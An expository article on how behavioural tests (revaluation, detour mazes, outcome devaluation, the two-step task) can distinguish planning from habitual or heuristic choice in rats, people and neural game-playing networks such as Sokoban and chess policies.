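# Telling planning from fast heuristic choice by behaviour, in people and in neural game-playing policies

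## What counts as planning, and what can choices alone show?

Planning means choosing an action by working out, at the time of choice, the consequences of possible future actions. A chess player plans when she sees that taking a pawn would let her opponent trap her queen, and leaves the pawn alone. People and animals also choose in ways that take less computation. A commuter turns left at a junction because she has always turned left there, and a beginner at chess takes whichever piece is worth most. An observer who sees only the choice often cannot tell which process produced it. Psychologists have designed tests that use choices, response times and people's own reports to distinguish these processes, and AI researchers have applied similar tests to neural networks that play games.

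Planning can only be tested indirectly. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a 2026 review by Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, describes it as an internal process that nobody can observe, and reports that the main way to study it is to fit a computational model to people's choices and check how closely the model predicts them. That method can separate two accounts of a decision only where they predict different choices, so much of the work in designing a test is building situations where a planner and a non-planner would choose differently.

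### Three distinctions

Writers on planning use three pairs of terms and often treat them as one.

Model-based and model-free control differ in the knowledge they use to make a choice. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) gives the usual account. A model-free system estimates the average reward of each action from experience and stores the estimates in what is effectively a look-up table. A model-based system learns which states follow which actions and what those states are worth, and uses that knowledge to compute an action's value when it has to choose. This takes more computation than looking up a stored value, but the result reflects whatever the system has most recently learned.

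Behaviour is goal-directed if it depends on the current value of its outcome. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of that value. Gershman and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, paired the food with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats continued. An experimenter can distinguish the two kinds of behaviour this way without any theory of stored values or models.

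Search and heuristic evaluation are two ways to score options. Search means generating several courses of action, evaluating their outcomes and choosing among them. A heuristic is a quick rule that scores a position or move from its visible features, such as the number of pieces each side has left, without looking ahead to its consequences.

The pairs overlap but are not equivalent. An agent that relies only on stored action values will usually look habitual, because it keeps pressing the lever after the food has lost its value. But a hand-written rule is heuristic without being model-free in the learning theorist's sense, because it wasn't learned from reward. Nearly every practical planner also relies on heuristics somewhere. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that N decisions with K options each make K to the power N sequences, so 30 options over five steps already give 24.3 million. A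 player therefore has to stop searching at some point and judge the position it has reached. Kuperwajs and colleagues' leading model of how people play four-in-a-row, a larger relative of noughts and crosses, builds a tree of moves and scores the positions at its tips with a weighted sum of board features. The useful question about such a player is how much of the choice comes from the tree and how much from the scoring rule.

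### A small decision tree

Suppose a player stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to room A, which has two boxes worth 8 and 2 points. The right corridor leads to room B, which has two boxes worth 6 and 5 points. The player takes one corridor and opens one box, and then the round ends.

A model-free chooser begins with stored values of zero and tries things out. After each round it moves the stored value of each action it took some fraction α of the way towards the points it received:

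new value = old value + α × (points received − old value)

As the learner settles on the better box in each room, its stored value for going left approaches 8 and its stored value for going right approaches 6, so it goes left. A planner who knows the layout takes the larger of 8 and 2 for the left corridor and the larger of 6 and 5 for the right, compares 8 with 6, and also goes left. Both would keep going left in further rounds, so their choices would not show which one is planning.

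Now the experimenter cuts the 8-point box to 1 point and tells both choosers so before the next round. The planner recomputes the value of left as 2, the better of 1 and 2. Right is still worth 6, so the planner goes right. The model-free chooser can't use what it was told. Its stored value for the left corridor changes only when it goes left and collects the points, so it goes left again. With α at 0.1, that value falls to 7.3, then 6.67, 6.10 and 5.59, and the chooser turns right only after the fourth poor round. From then on the two agree again, so only the few choices just after the change can tell them apart. In this procedure, which psychologists call revaluation, the experimenter changes what an outcome is worth, or what an action leads to, and checks whether choice changes at once.

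Two other choosers make planning harder to identify from choices alone. One uses a successor representation, a stored prediction of which states will follow the present one. It has learned that going left ends at the first box in room A, and it multiplies that prediction by the box's current value. The other follows a rule of thumb and takes the corridor on the side where the largest number is visible. The table shows what each chooser does after the outcome changes and after the route changes. In the route change, the 8 returns but the corridors cross, so left leads to room B.

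| Chooser | Original layout | The 8 becomes 1 | The corridors cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | left (8 against 6) | right (2 against 6) | right (6 against 8) |
| Stored action values | left (8 against 6) | left (8 against 6) | left (8 against 6) |
| Successor representation | left (8 against 6) | right (1 against 6) | left (8 against 6) |
| Largest visible number | left | right | left |

Changing the outcome detects the use of stored values but not the other two shortcuts. Crossing the corridors detects all three. A rule of thumb that traces each corridor to its room would still pass both tests. A revaluation test therefore rules out only particular shortcuts, and the strength of its evidence depends on which shortcuts the player could have used.

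### How a network comes to choose

A neural policy is a trained network that maps its input, and any memory it has, to a choice of action. It usually outputs a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how input becomes output. During a test, researchers normally keep the weights fixed, or frozen, so any adaptation must come from the network's input or memory.

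Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used reward to train networks on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of the reward still to come. The training algorithm makes an action more probable in similar situations when it leads to more reward than estimated, and less probable when it leads to less. This method is called "model-free", a term that describes how the weights are changed and doesn't specify what the finished network computes when it picks a move. Guez and colleagues explored whether planning could arise in a network that nobody had designed to plan.

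The other way is to imitate a search program. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of simulated continuations and visits the promising ones more often. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used games in which Leela had searched 600 positions for each move, and trained a network to predict the share of visits each possible move received. A move that received 420 of the 600 visits had a target of 0.7. This is amortised planning, because the designers use search to train the network, which later gives something like the searcher's answer without searching.

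The computation a policy can do when choosing a move depends on its architecture. A feed-forward network passes each position once through a fixed stack of layers, so easy and hard positions get the same amount of computation. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. The best of Guez and colleagues' networks applies its three layers three times at every step and carries its memory into the next, so it can in principle continue a calculation it has already begun. A network can also be paired with a search program. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a 2025 study of Leela's network, explains that the policy proposes moves for the search to explore, while a second output of the same network predicts the game's result from each position the search reaches. Such a combined system undoubtedly plans, because its program explicitly includes a search.

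The search can make an enormous difference to strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) a single network scores 1,658 Elo when it plays its policy's moves directly and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. (Elo is the rating scale of chess; a lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76 per cent.)

### Planning by its effects or by its mechanism

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They asked how textbook definitions, many of which require explicit look-ahead with a model of the environment, should apply to a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. Under their alternative, which they call behaviourist, a planning agent should have three properties. It should generalise to new situations in a space too large to learn case by case. It should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value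 of every chess position. It should also make good use of extra time to think. Their recurrent network did well on all three.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) objected that this left the claim of internal planning imprecise, and offered definitions based on mechanism. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model, such as a logistic regression, can predict the future actions from the network's internal state, and if changing that state changes the actions to match. Search is a stronger condition: the system must generate multiple plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and choose the plan with the highest value. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network of Guez's design causally represents a plan, but concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search.

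The mechanistic and behavioural definitions can disagree about the same system. A chess player reciting a memorised opening has a plan under the mechanistic definition, and the plan causes her moves, but she need not be working anything out. A perfect imitator of a search program would meet Guez and colleagues' behavioural criteria without generating any alternatives. If planning means working out consequences at the time of choice, then it is a process, and the behavioural criteria are evidence of it, not its definition. Some of these criteria are better evidence than others. Efficient learning reflects how a system acquired its abilities, so it is weak evidence about how the system made any one choice. Generalisation is weaker evidence than it seems, because heuristics such as counting pieces also apply to positions nobody has seen before.

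### The lookup-table argument

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behavioural evidence could never be enough, even in principle, though he was writing about intelligence in general rather than planning. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a large team with enough time could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next line. The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

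In a variant of the machine, the programmers store a tree with one reply for each thing the judge might type. A complete book of replies for a board game has the same form. A player using such a book would make the same moves as a planner in every position, including those in any test, without working out their consequences.

Block also describes a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and relays each one's moves to the other. He looks brilliant, and he is bound to take one point from the two games, but the grandmasters do all the planning.

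The usual reply is that no such table could exist for a task of substantial size. Kuperwajs and colleagues put the number of unfinished positions in four-in-a-row, played on a board of only 4 by 9 squares, at about 1.2 × 10^16. At one byte each, a table of replies would fill 12 petabytes. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has only 1.29 million weights. Guez and colleagues used the same reasoning in choosing puzzles that a program generates afresh, so that an agent could not simply memorise what to do.

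This rules out a literal table as an explanation of what real networks do in large games, though it does not refute Block, who claimed only that his machine was possible in principle. In small tasks, a table is still feasible. If each box in the example above can hold from 0 to 9 points and the corridors can run straight or crossed, there are 20,000 possible layouts, and a network could store an answer to every one. Many of the tasks that psychologists use are about this size. Even in large games, a network could use heuristics instead of planning, because they need little storage and cover every position. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes networks that were built by hand from such rules and beat a random opponent at Connect Four in over 99 per cent of games.

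### Strong chess without search

Sufficiently strong play would prove planning if heuristics alone could not produce it, and chess is the best place to test this. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16, a leading search engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They then trained a feed-forward network of 270 million weights on the resulting 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, the program uses the network to score each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

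This network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans on the website Lichess at blitz, a fast form of chess. Memorisation cannot account for that, since only 14.7 per cent of the positions in a test set of ordinary games, and 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions, also occurred in training. Most of the repeated positions from ordinary games came from the first few moves. The network also differs from Block's Jones, who needs a grandmaster at the other end of the line, because nobody ever calculated an answer for it to repeat in most of the positions it meets.

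The rating needs some care, because the network reached only 2,299 against other programs on the same site. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two pools of players may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. It scored several winning moves alike and had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could drift from one winning line to another. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves once victory was practically certain. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, decline to call any such network a grandmaster, because nobody has tested one at classical time controls.

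Later networks are stronger. On a scale that fixes the older network at 2,299, Monroe and colleagues rate theirs at 2,374 when it plays its policy's first choice from a single pass, and at 2,466 when it scores the position after each legal move. The strongest programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings from April 2026 of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela with its search, on yet another scale.

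In Ruoss and colleagues' own tournament, AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, was rated 2,470 with 400 simulations of tree search per move. Leela's value network, with no search beyond scoring the position after each legal move, was rated 2,418. On puzzles, Leela's network scored slightly higher, with 95.9 per cent to AlphaZero's 95.6. AlphaZero certainly plans, but nobody could identify it as the planner from the ratings or the puzzle scores. Puzzle scores are a poor guide even to playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network on puzzles alone, and it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 Elo.

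The searchless networks may still plan. "Searchless" means that no search program runs outside the network. Successive layers might carry out something like look-ahead within a single pass, and Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence of this in one of Leela's networks. High ratings are compatible with either such look-ahead or very good pattern recognition.

### A standard for behavioural tests

A behavioural test of planning needs checking before anyone relies on it. It is valid for networks if known planners pass, known non-planners of similar strength fail, and its assumptions hold for a system with frozen weights.

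Any network joined to a search program is a known planner, but known non-planners are harder to find. A network built by hand from heuristics qualifies, but a strong searchless network does not, because whether it plans internally is the question at issue. The planners and non-planners must be similar in strength because a weak player fails most tests for reasons unrelated to planning. If the version of a chess network rated 3,251 passes a test and the version rated 1,658 fails it, the test may have measured only skill.

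The condition about frozen weights is needed because psychologists devised many of these tests for people and animals who keep learning during the experiment, and the result depends on how their choices shift after each reward. In the fork example, we could identify the model-free chooser because it needed four poor rounds to change its choice. A policy with frozen weights, no memory and no view of the points in the boxes would keep going left. If it could see the points, it might turn right at once, because its training covered similar layouts. Neither case produces the slow correction, so a test that relies on it won't work.

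## Does the player change course at once when a goal or a route changes?

Psychologists were changing goals and routes in mazes long before theories of stored values or successor representations existed. The experiments arose from a debate about whether animals learn anything beyond which actions are rewarded.

### Rats in mazes

In 1930 many psychologists held, following Edward Thorndike, that an animal learns an action only when something satisfying follows it. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze daily and counted their wrong turns. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found food only from day 11. The third group made many errors until then, but almost as soon as they had eaten in the maze, their errors fell to the level of the rats fed from the start. Ormrod's (2008) textbook gives the usual conclusion that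 the late-fed rats must have been learning all along without showing it. Tolman called this latent learning.

A rat that relied only on stored action values would have started from scratch on day 11 and improved at the first group's pace. The late-fed rats combined what they had separately learned about the maze's layout and the food's location. They need not have worked out a route at each turn, because a successor representation built up over ten days of wandering would produce the same sudden improvement once one place acquired a value.

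A detour changes the route but not the goal. In another maze from 1930, Tolman and Honzik gave rats a short, a middle and a long path to the same food. The short and middle paths shared their last stretch. The rats learned to prefer the short path, and to take the middle one when the short one was blocked near its start. When the experimenters put the block in the shared stretch, most of the rats took the long path. A rat that simply switched to its second choice would have tried the middle path, which was now blocked too. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman argued from results like this that rats learn something like a map of their surroundings.

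This is a good test because the block is placed where the rat's usual fallback is the wrong choice, so a rat that chooses correctly must have used more than a ranking of paths.

### Making the reward worthless

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson studied this question in a much simpler setting in 1981, with a rat, a lever and food pellets. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure. A hungry rat first learns to press the lever for pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter then devalues the pellets, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by giving it lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after it eats them. The rat then returns to the lever. If it presses less than a rat whose pellets have kept their value, it must have learned that pressing produces pellets, and it must be using their current value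 to decide whether to press.

In the final stage the lever produces no pellets, a condition called extinction. If pellets still arrived, the rat would press, eat one, feel disgust and press less the next time. A learner with only stored values would also press less, as the model-free chooser at the fork changed its choice after four poor rounds. Withholding the pellets prevents this new learning, so any difference between the groups must come from what the rats knew when they returned. Because every rat presses less and less when no pellets come, the experimenter needs the comparison group and can use only a short stretch of behaviour.

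Adams's 1982 experiments showed the effect of long training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing.

Brain experiments in rats also provide a check on the behavioural test. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments that disrupted the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that contributes to habits. The animals' actions stayed sensitive to devaluation. So in rats, researchers have something close to a known non-planner, the overtrained animal, and a way to reverse the effect of overtraining.

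### Why people are a harder case

The same transition is hard to produce in people. For years only one experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown it. Their 31 participants learned to press keys for two snacks, 16 of them over one day and 15 over three. Each participant then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it, and returned to the keys. The three-day group kept pressing for that snack more than the one-day group did.

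De Wit and colleagues tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to make longer training produce stronger habits, and failed each time. They used two versions of a task in which people avoid something unpleasant, a "slips-of-action" task in which the experimenter tells people that some outcomes have lost their value, and two repetitions of the snack experiment. Small samples are unlikely to explain why the repetitions failed. Based on the size of Tricomi's effect, eight people per group would have given an 80 per cent chance of finding it again, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24.

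In one of the avoidance experiments, 74 students took such a test with electrodes on both wrists. A white rectangle on the left of a screen meant a shock to the left wrist unless the student pressed the left pedal within 750 milliseconds, and the right side worked the same way. A rectangle in the centre was safe. One group had two training trials with each rectangle and the other had 33. The experimenter then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the student so. Nine test trials followed with no shocks, though the students didn't know there would be none. A student acting out of habit would keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist.

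The failures have several possible explanations. The extended training in that experiment took about a quarter of an hour, while most everyday habits form over years. Telling people that a shock is now impossible may also prompt them to deliberate, which nausea doesn't do to a rat. De Wit and colleagues also reinterpret earlier studies in which people with compulsive disorders kept responding for devalued outcomes. If extra training doesn't reduce sensitivity to an outcome's value, those patients may have weak goal-directed control and ordinary habits. The test measures only the balance between the two, so a person can fail it because goal-directed control is weak or because habits are strong.

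Later work has not settled the matter. A 2023 study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, trained people with a game on their phones and did find less sensitivity to devaluation after longer training. But the most engaged players, who got more training and more rewards than the others, were more likely to remain goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour rather than to habits, which counts against treating "model-free" and "habitual" as the same thing. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used the other standard measure, in which pressing starts to prevent the reward, and it did not reveal habits either.

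A person who passes a devaluation test has used the outcome's present value, but one who fails may have a habit, may have forgotten which response earned which outcome, or may not have believed the experimenter. If researchers can't reliably induce habits in people, they can't check that people with habits fail the test. They can run this check on networks, because they can build one that certainly chooses by a rule.

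### Changing the reward or changing the route

Passing a devaluation test doesn't establish planning either, because a learner with a successor representation passes it too, as at the fork. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define the representation's entry for states s and x as the expected sum of discounted visits to x after leaving s, so distant visits count for less. If M(s, x) is that entry, then

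value of s = sum over all x of M(s, x) × reward at x

A new reward changes every value immediately, but the learner built each entry M(s, x) from past journeys, so those entries still reflect the old route after a route changes.

Momennejad and colleagues used this difference to tell three kinds of learner apart in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). In a simplified version of their design, start A leads to C and then to E, which pays 10, while start B leads to D and then to F, which pays 1. People learn both chains and come to prefer A. In the next phase they start at C or D and never visit A or B. For some people, the rewards have swapped, so E pays 1 and F pays 10. For others, the routes have swapped instead, so C leads to F and D leads to E. Everyone then chooses between A and B, and the right answer in both conditions is now B.

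The table gives each learner's values for the two starts, with each further step discounted by a factor of 0.9.

| Learner | After training | After the rewards swap | After the routes swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A 9, B 0.9: chooses A | A 9, B 0.9: chooses A | A 9, B 0.9: chooses A |
| Successor representation | A 9, B 0.9: chooses A | A 0.9, B 9: chooses B | A 9, B 0.9: chooses A |
| Model-based | A 9, B 0.9: chooses A | A 0.9, B 9: chooses B | A 0.9, B 9: chooses B |

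The model-free learner fails both times because it revises its value for A only when it sets out from A. The successor learner has the same trouble with its predictions. After each step from s to a next state s′, it adjusts its entries by the rule

new M(s, x) = old M(s, x) + η × (1 if s′ is x, otherwise 0, + 0.9 × M(s′, x) − old M(s, x))

where η is a learning rate. While people practise from C, this corrects the entries for C. The entry that links A to E stays at 0.9 until the learner next walks from A.

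Momennejad and colleagues found that people changed their choice after both kinds of swap, but more reliably after the rewards swapped. Model-based learning alone predicts no difference between the swaps, and the successor representation alone predicts no change after a route swap. The researchers concluded that people use a mixture of the two.

A route change is therefore the stricter test, but two kinds of shortcut can pass it. First, a learner might go over its memories in the pause before the final choice, imagining the step from A to C and then from C to F, and correct its stored values. It would then only have to look them up when it chose. Second, an animal might have joined actions into fixed chains. Mugan and colleagues expect an animal that plans over such chains to behave very similarly to one that merely has a habit of starting each chain in the right circumstances. They turn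 to brain recordings to tell the two apart, since only the planner should represent the goal at the moment of choice.

Mugan and colleagues also describe a task in which rats run down a central track and turn left or right for food. The rule may reward left turns, right turns or alternation, and it changes without warning. Early in training, the rats hesitate at difficult turns and look one way and then the other, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. With practice they stop hesitating and run nearly identical paths, but the hesitation returns when the rule changes. Experimenters can therefore measure hesitation as well as the choice, though only in players that are free to take their time.

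### A change the network cannot see

If an experimenter repeats the Adams design on a trained policy with frozen weights, and the points it earns become worthless without any change in what it observes, the policy will carry on as before. This version of the test can't distinguish planning from heuristic choice, because a network that planned carefully using the points' old value would carry on too.

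Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied a detour of this kind. Their mazes are 8-by-8 grids with the start and goal in opposite corners. Two walls cross the grid, each with a gap at its left or right end. The researchers trained the agent and then moved the gaps. The agent's network receives only the agent's coordinates, so it has no information about the change and, without search, would head for the old gaps. They didn't test the network that way. Every agent they compared also used a search program, which simulates moves in the altered maze and so works with the correct walls.

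A planner with a correct model ought to find the new gaps. Standard AlphaZero did not when the researchers swapped both gaps to the opposite ends, and its results hardly improved even with a fairly large budget of simulations. The reason lies in how its search picks moves to explore. It gives each move the score

average value found so far + C × network's probability for the move × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

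and follows the highest. C is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The network also supplies the value of each new position, and it still rates the squares near the old gap highly. When a simulated move runs into the new wall, the agent stays where it is and pays no penalty. Its estimate falls only through discounting, by 5 per cent a step. After 14 bumps in a row, about half of the original value would remain. The search therefore spends its simulations on the wall.

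Tamassia and Böhmer's modified program solves the same mazes with a small budget. It sets C to zero, so it follows its best estimates deep into the maze. It keeps the useful part of its search tree from one move to the next, and it cuts off any simulated path that returns to a square it has already visited. The last change matters most, because without it the program scored close to zero at every budget in their comparison. In one trial, that version built a tree of 512 positions from a single square, and its search still never got past the wall.

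Both programs plan by any definition, and both use the same trained network, but only one passes the detour test. Failing to change course is therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't plan, even when it has all the information it needs, because the estimates that guide a search can mislead it.

An experimenter could follow Adams more closely by unfreezing the weights for the devaluation stage alone. In the earlier example, the experimenter would put the network directly into room A, train it there on the reduced box, freeze the weights again and return it to the fork. But the network uses the same weights in every situation, so training in room A may change what it does at the fork even if it doesn't reason from one to the other. A comparison network would need the same extra training with the box left at 8 points, just as the rats needed a comparison group whose pellets had kept their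 value.

### A change the network can see

Many policies take their goal as part of their input, so they can change course on the next step when the goal moves. This shows that the goal influences the choice, but it doesn't show whether the policy planned. Training may have covered that goal from that position many times, in which case the network needs only the response it learned for that combination of position and goal.

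The test is informative when the network can see the change but never encountered the resulting combination of walls and goal in training. Suppose the network sees the whole maze, and ten wall layouts and ten goal positions make 100 mazes. The designer withholds ten mazes from training so that each layout and each goal still appears in nine training mazes. A test starts in a training maze, then moves the goal, or opens and closes gaps, to turn it into one of the withheld ten. Unfamiliar walls or goals can't explain a failure, since the network has trained on all of them, and a success can't come from recalling a stored answer for that maze, since the network never trained on it.

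Success could still come from a simple rule, since heading straight for the goal works in many mazes, as does copying the move that was right in the most similar training maze. The test should therefore follow the example of Tolman and Honzik's block and use only withheld mazes in which both rules give the wrong move. It also needs changes that should not matter, such as closing a gap far from the best route. A planner should carry on as before, whereas a network that reacts to any altered wall will turn needlessly.

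The experimenter should score the first move at which the old and new plans diverge. Extinction (withholding rewards during the test) is unnecessary for a network with frozen weights and no memory, because the network cannot learn from the test. It is needed for a recurrent policy that receives its rewards as input, since that policy can learn within its memory even when its weights are fixed. The two-step task, a laboratory game in which rewards drift from round to round, depends on this kind of learning. Frozen weights give one clear advantage over human subjects, because the network cannot rehearse the new route during the pause unless somebody runs it.

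The test still needs to be checked on players known to plan and players known not to. The known planner must search well enough to escape the trap that caught AlphaZero. Presenting new positions under unchanged rules is a different test, because the player has no earlier course to abandon.

### A devaluation experiment for language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose but have not run a devaluation experiment for agents built on language models. Their question comes from psychiatry. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they had been told were now worthless. The patients also knew less than healthy participants about which response earned which outcome. Two explanations have been offered, a deficit in goal-directed control and an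 excess of habit.

In the proposed experiment, an agent learns by reward to give certain responses to certain cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or by telling the agent that the outcome is worthless. Both copies are then tested without feedback. If the cause is excess habit, only the copy with long training should keep responding for the devalued outcome, and it should still predict correctly what each response earns. If the cause is weak goal-directed control, both copies should keep responding, and both should predict the outcomes less accurately.

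It is also useful to test whether any network being studied has learned what each response produces. An agent that never learned this cannot change course when the outcome loses its value, and an experimenter who looked only at its choices might well mistake its ignorance for habit.

Schulz and Scheuber do not expect the choices to decide between the two accounts. They argue that devaluation tasks are simple and an agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so its behaviour alone rules out few explanations. Language models raise a further problem because their training text describes habits and how people act on them. A model might therefore produce the expected pattern by continuing a familiar kind of story. Schulz and Scheuber suggest two checks. The first is to have other language models predict the result in advance. A result they predict would not count as evidence. The second is to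 give an untrained copy of the agent a written description of the training. If this copy behaves like the trained one, the training may have added nothing beyond what a description could supply.

The proposal therefore relies on an intervention inside the network. The experimenter silences whatever links the cue directly to the response and checks whether sensitivity to the outcome returns, much as it persists in rats with a disrupted striatum. This works only if the goal-directed and habitual parts of the network can be separated, and Schulz and Scheuber accept that in some agents they can't. The caution about simple tasks applies fully to a policy trained only on a game, but the problem with text doesn't, because its training included no text about habits.

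### Holding a model and planning with it

An agent that could reach any of many goals, each several steps away, would pass most goal-change tests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that such an agent must hold accurate information about how its environment works, whatever its design and training.

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent sees the current state in full. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the engineer, then raise the alarm", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent qualifies if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues show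 that anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has a probability of 0.5 and the agent performs at most 10 per cent below the best possible, the error bound is 0.25 at a goal depth of 10, 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500, so agents that can achieve longer goals must carry more accurate information about transitions.

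The proof makes the agent choose between two ways of meeting a goal. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent can either press the left button and then push the door ten times with at most k openings, or press the right button and then push it ten times with more than k openings. Its first press commits it to one option. The chance of at most six openings is 35 per cent, so for k = 6 a perfect agent presses right. The chance of at most seven is 62 per cent, so for k = 7 it presses left. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the door opens about seven times in ten, without ever pushing it. A less capable agent may switch at a slightly lower or higher k, and the bound allows for this.

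Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The procedure still recovered the transitions with a low average error. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, this error shrank at about the rate the theorem gives. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random (if δ is below one half) and to agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough.

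The one exception is an agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent need not have learned the probabilities at all. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent whose policy is perfect for all such one-step goals, whatever the probabilities are.

The result shows that a network trained by a model-free method can still encode the consequences of its actions. It doesn't establish planning, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that the policy encodes a model but make no claim about how the agent uses it. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions with a lookup table like Block's, which lists the right action for every goal and every state of a small environment. The experimenter could extract the door's probability from the agent's answers, even though the agent only looks up each action. Amortised planning could likewise produce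 a network whose policy encodes a model but which doesn't plan when it chooses an action.

Conversely, Richens and colleagues note that an agent might learn a good model but plan badly with it, in which case it would miss the required success rate and the procedure might fail to recover that model.

The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanged world, like the reward swap in Momennejad's design. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge, because the agent needs to know which parts of its world cause which others. Transition probabilities alone don't always determine these causal relations.

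The successor representation shows how close a system can come to having a model without planning. Carvalho and colleagues give the formula for its table of predictions, M, in terms of T, the table of step-by-step transitions under the learner's usual behaviour: M = T(I − γT)⁻¹, where γ is the discount and I the identity matrix. Solving for T gives T = (I + γM)⁻¹M, so the predictions are enough to recover the transitions exactly. The successor learner never does this calculation, so it goes on choosing A when the routes swap.

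## What does the two-step task measure, in people and in networks?

A devaluation experiment gives only a few useful choices per participant, the ones made just after the outcome loses its value. The two-step task repeats the test on every trial. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues let the rewards drift throughout, so a planner has to keep recalculating what the first choice is worth. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Kool, Cushman and Gershman call the two-step task the dominant method for separating model-based from model-free control in people.

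### One trial in numbers

On each trial, the participant first picks one of two Tibetan characters, A or B. A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. Psychologists call the more likely result a common transition and the other a rare one. Each screen offers its own two options, and the participant picks one and either wins money or gets nothing. The chances of winning on these four options drift slowly and independently between 25 and 75 per cent, but the chances of reaching each screen after A or B stay fixed.

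For simplicity, suppose each screen has one option, the player initially values everything at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. She picks A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, and wins 1 point. Her estimate for blue rises to 0.75.

A model-free chooser credits the character she picked. Her value for A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, so she picks A again. A model-based chooser works out both values from the transition chances:

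value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

She switches to B because B usually leads to the screen that just rewarded her. The table shows the same calculation for all four possible outcomes of picking A.

| Transition and result | Model-free values | Model-free choice | Model-based values | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, win | A 0.75, B 0.5 | A | A 0.675, B 0.575 | A |
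| Common, no win | A 0.25, B 0.5 | B | A 0.325, B 0.425 | B |
| Rare, win | A 0.75, B 0.5 | A | A 0.575, B 0.675 | B |
| Rare, no win | A 0.25, B 0.5 | B | A 0.425, B 0.325 | A |

The two choosers agree after common transitions but disagree after rare ones. Experimenters therefore count how often a participant repeats the opening choice after each combination of reward and transition. If repetition depends only on whether the previous trial was rewarded, the participant looks model-free. If a rare transition reverses the effect of the reward (an interaction between reward and transition), the participant looks model-based.

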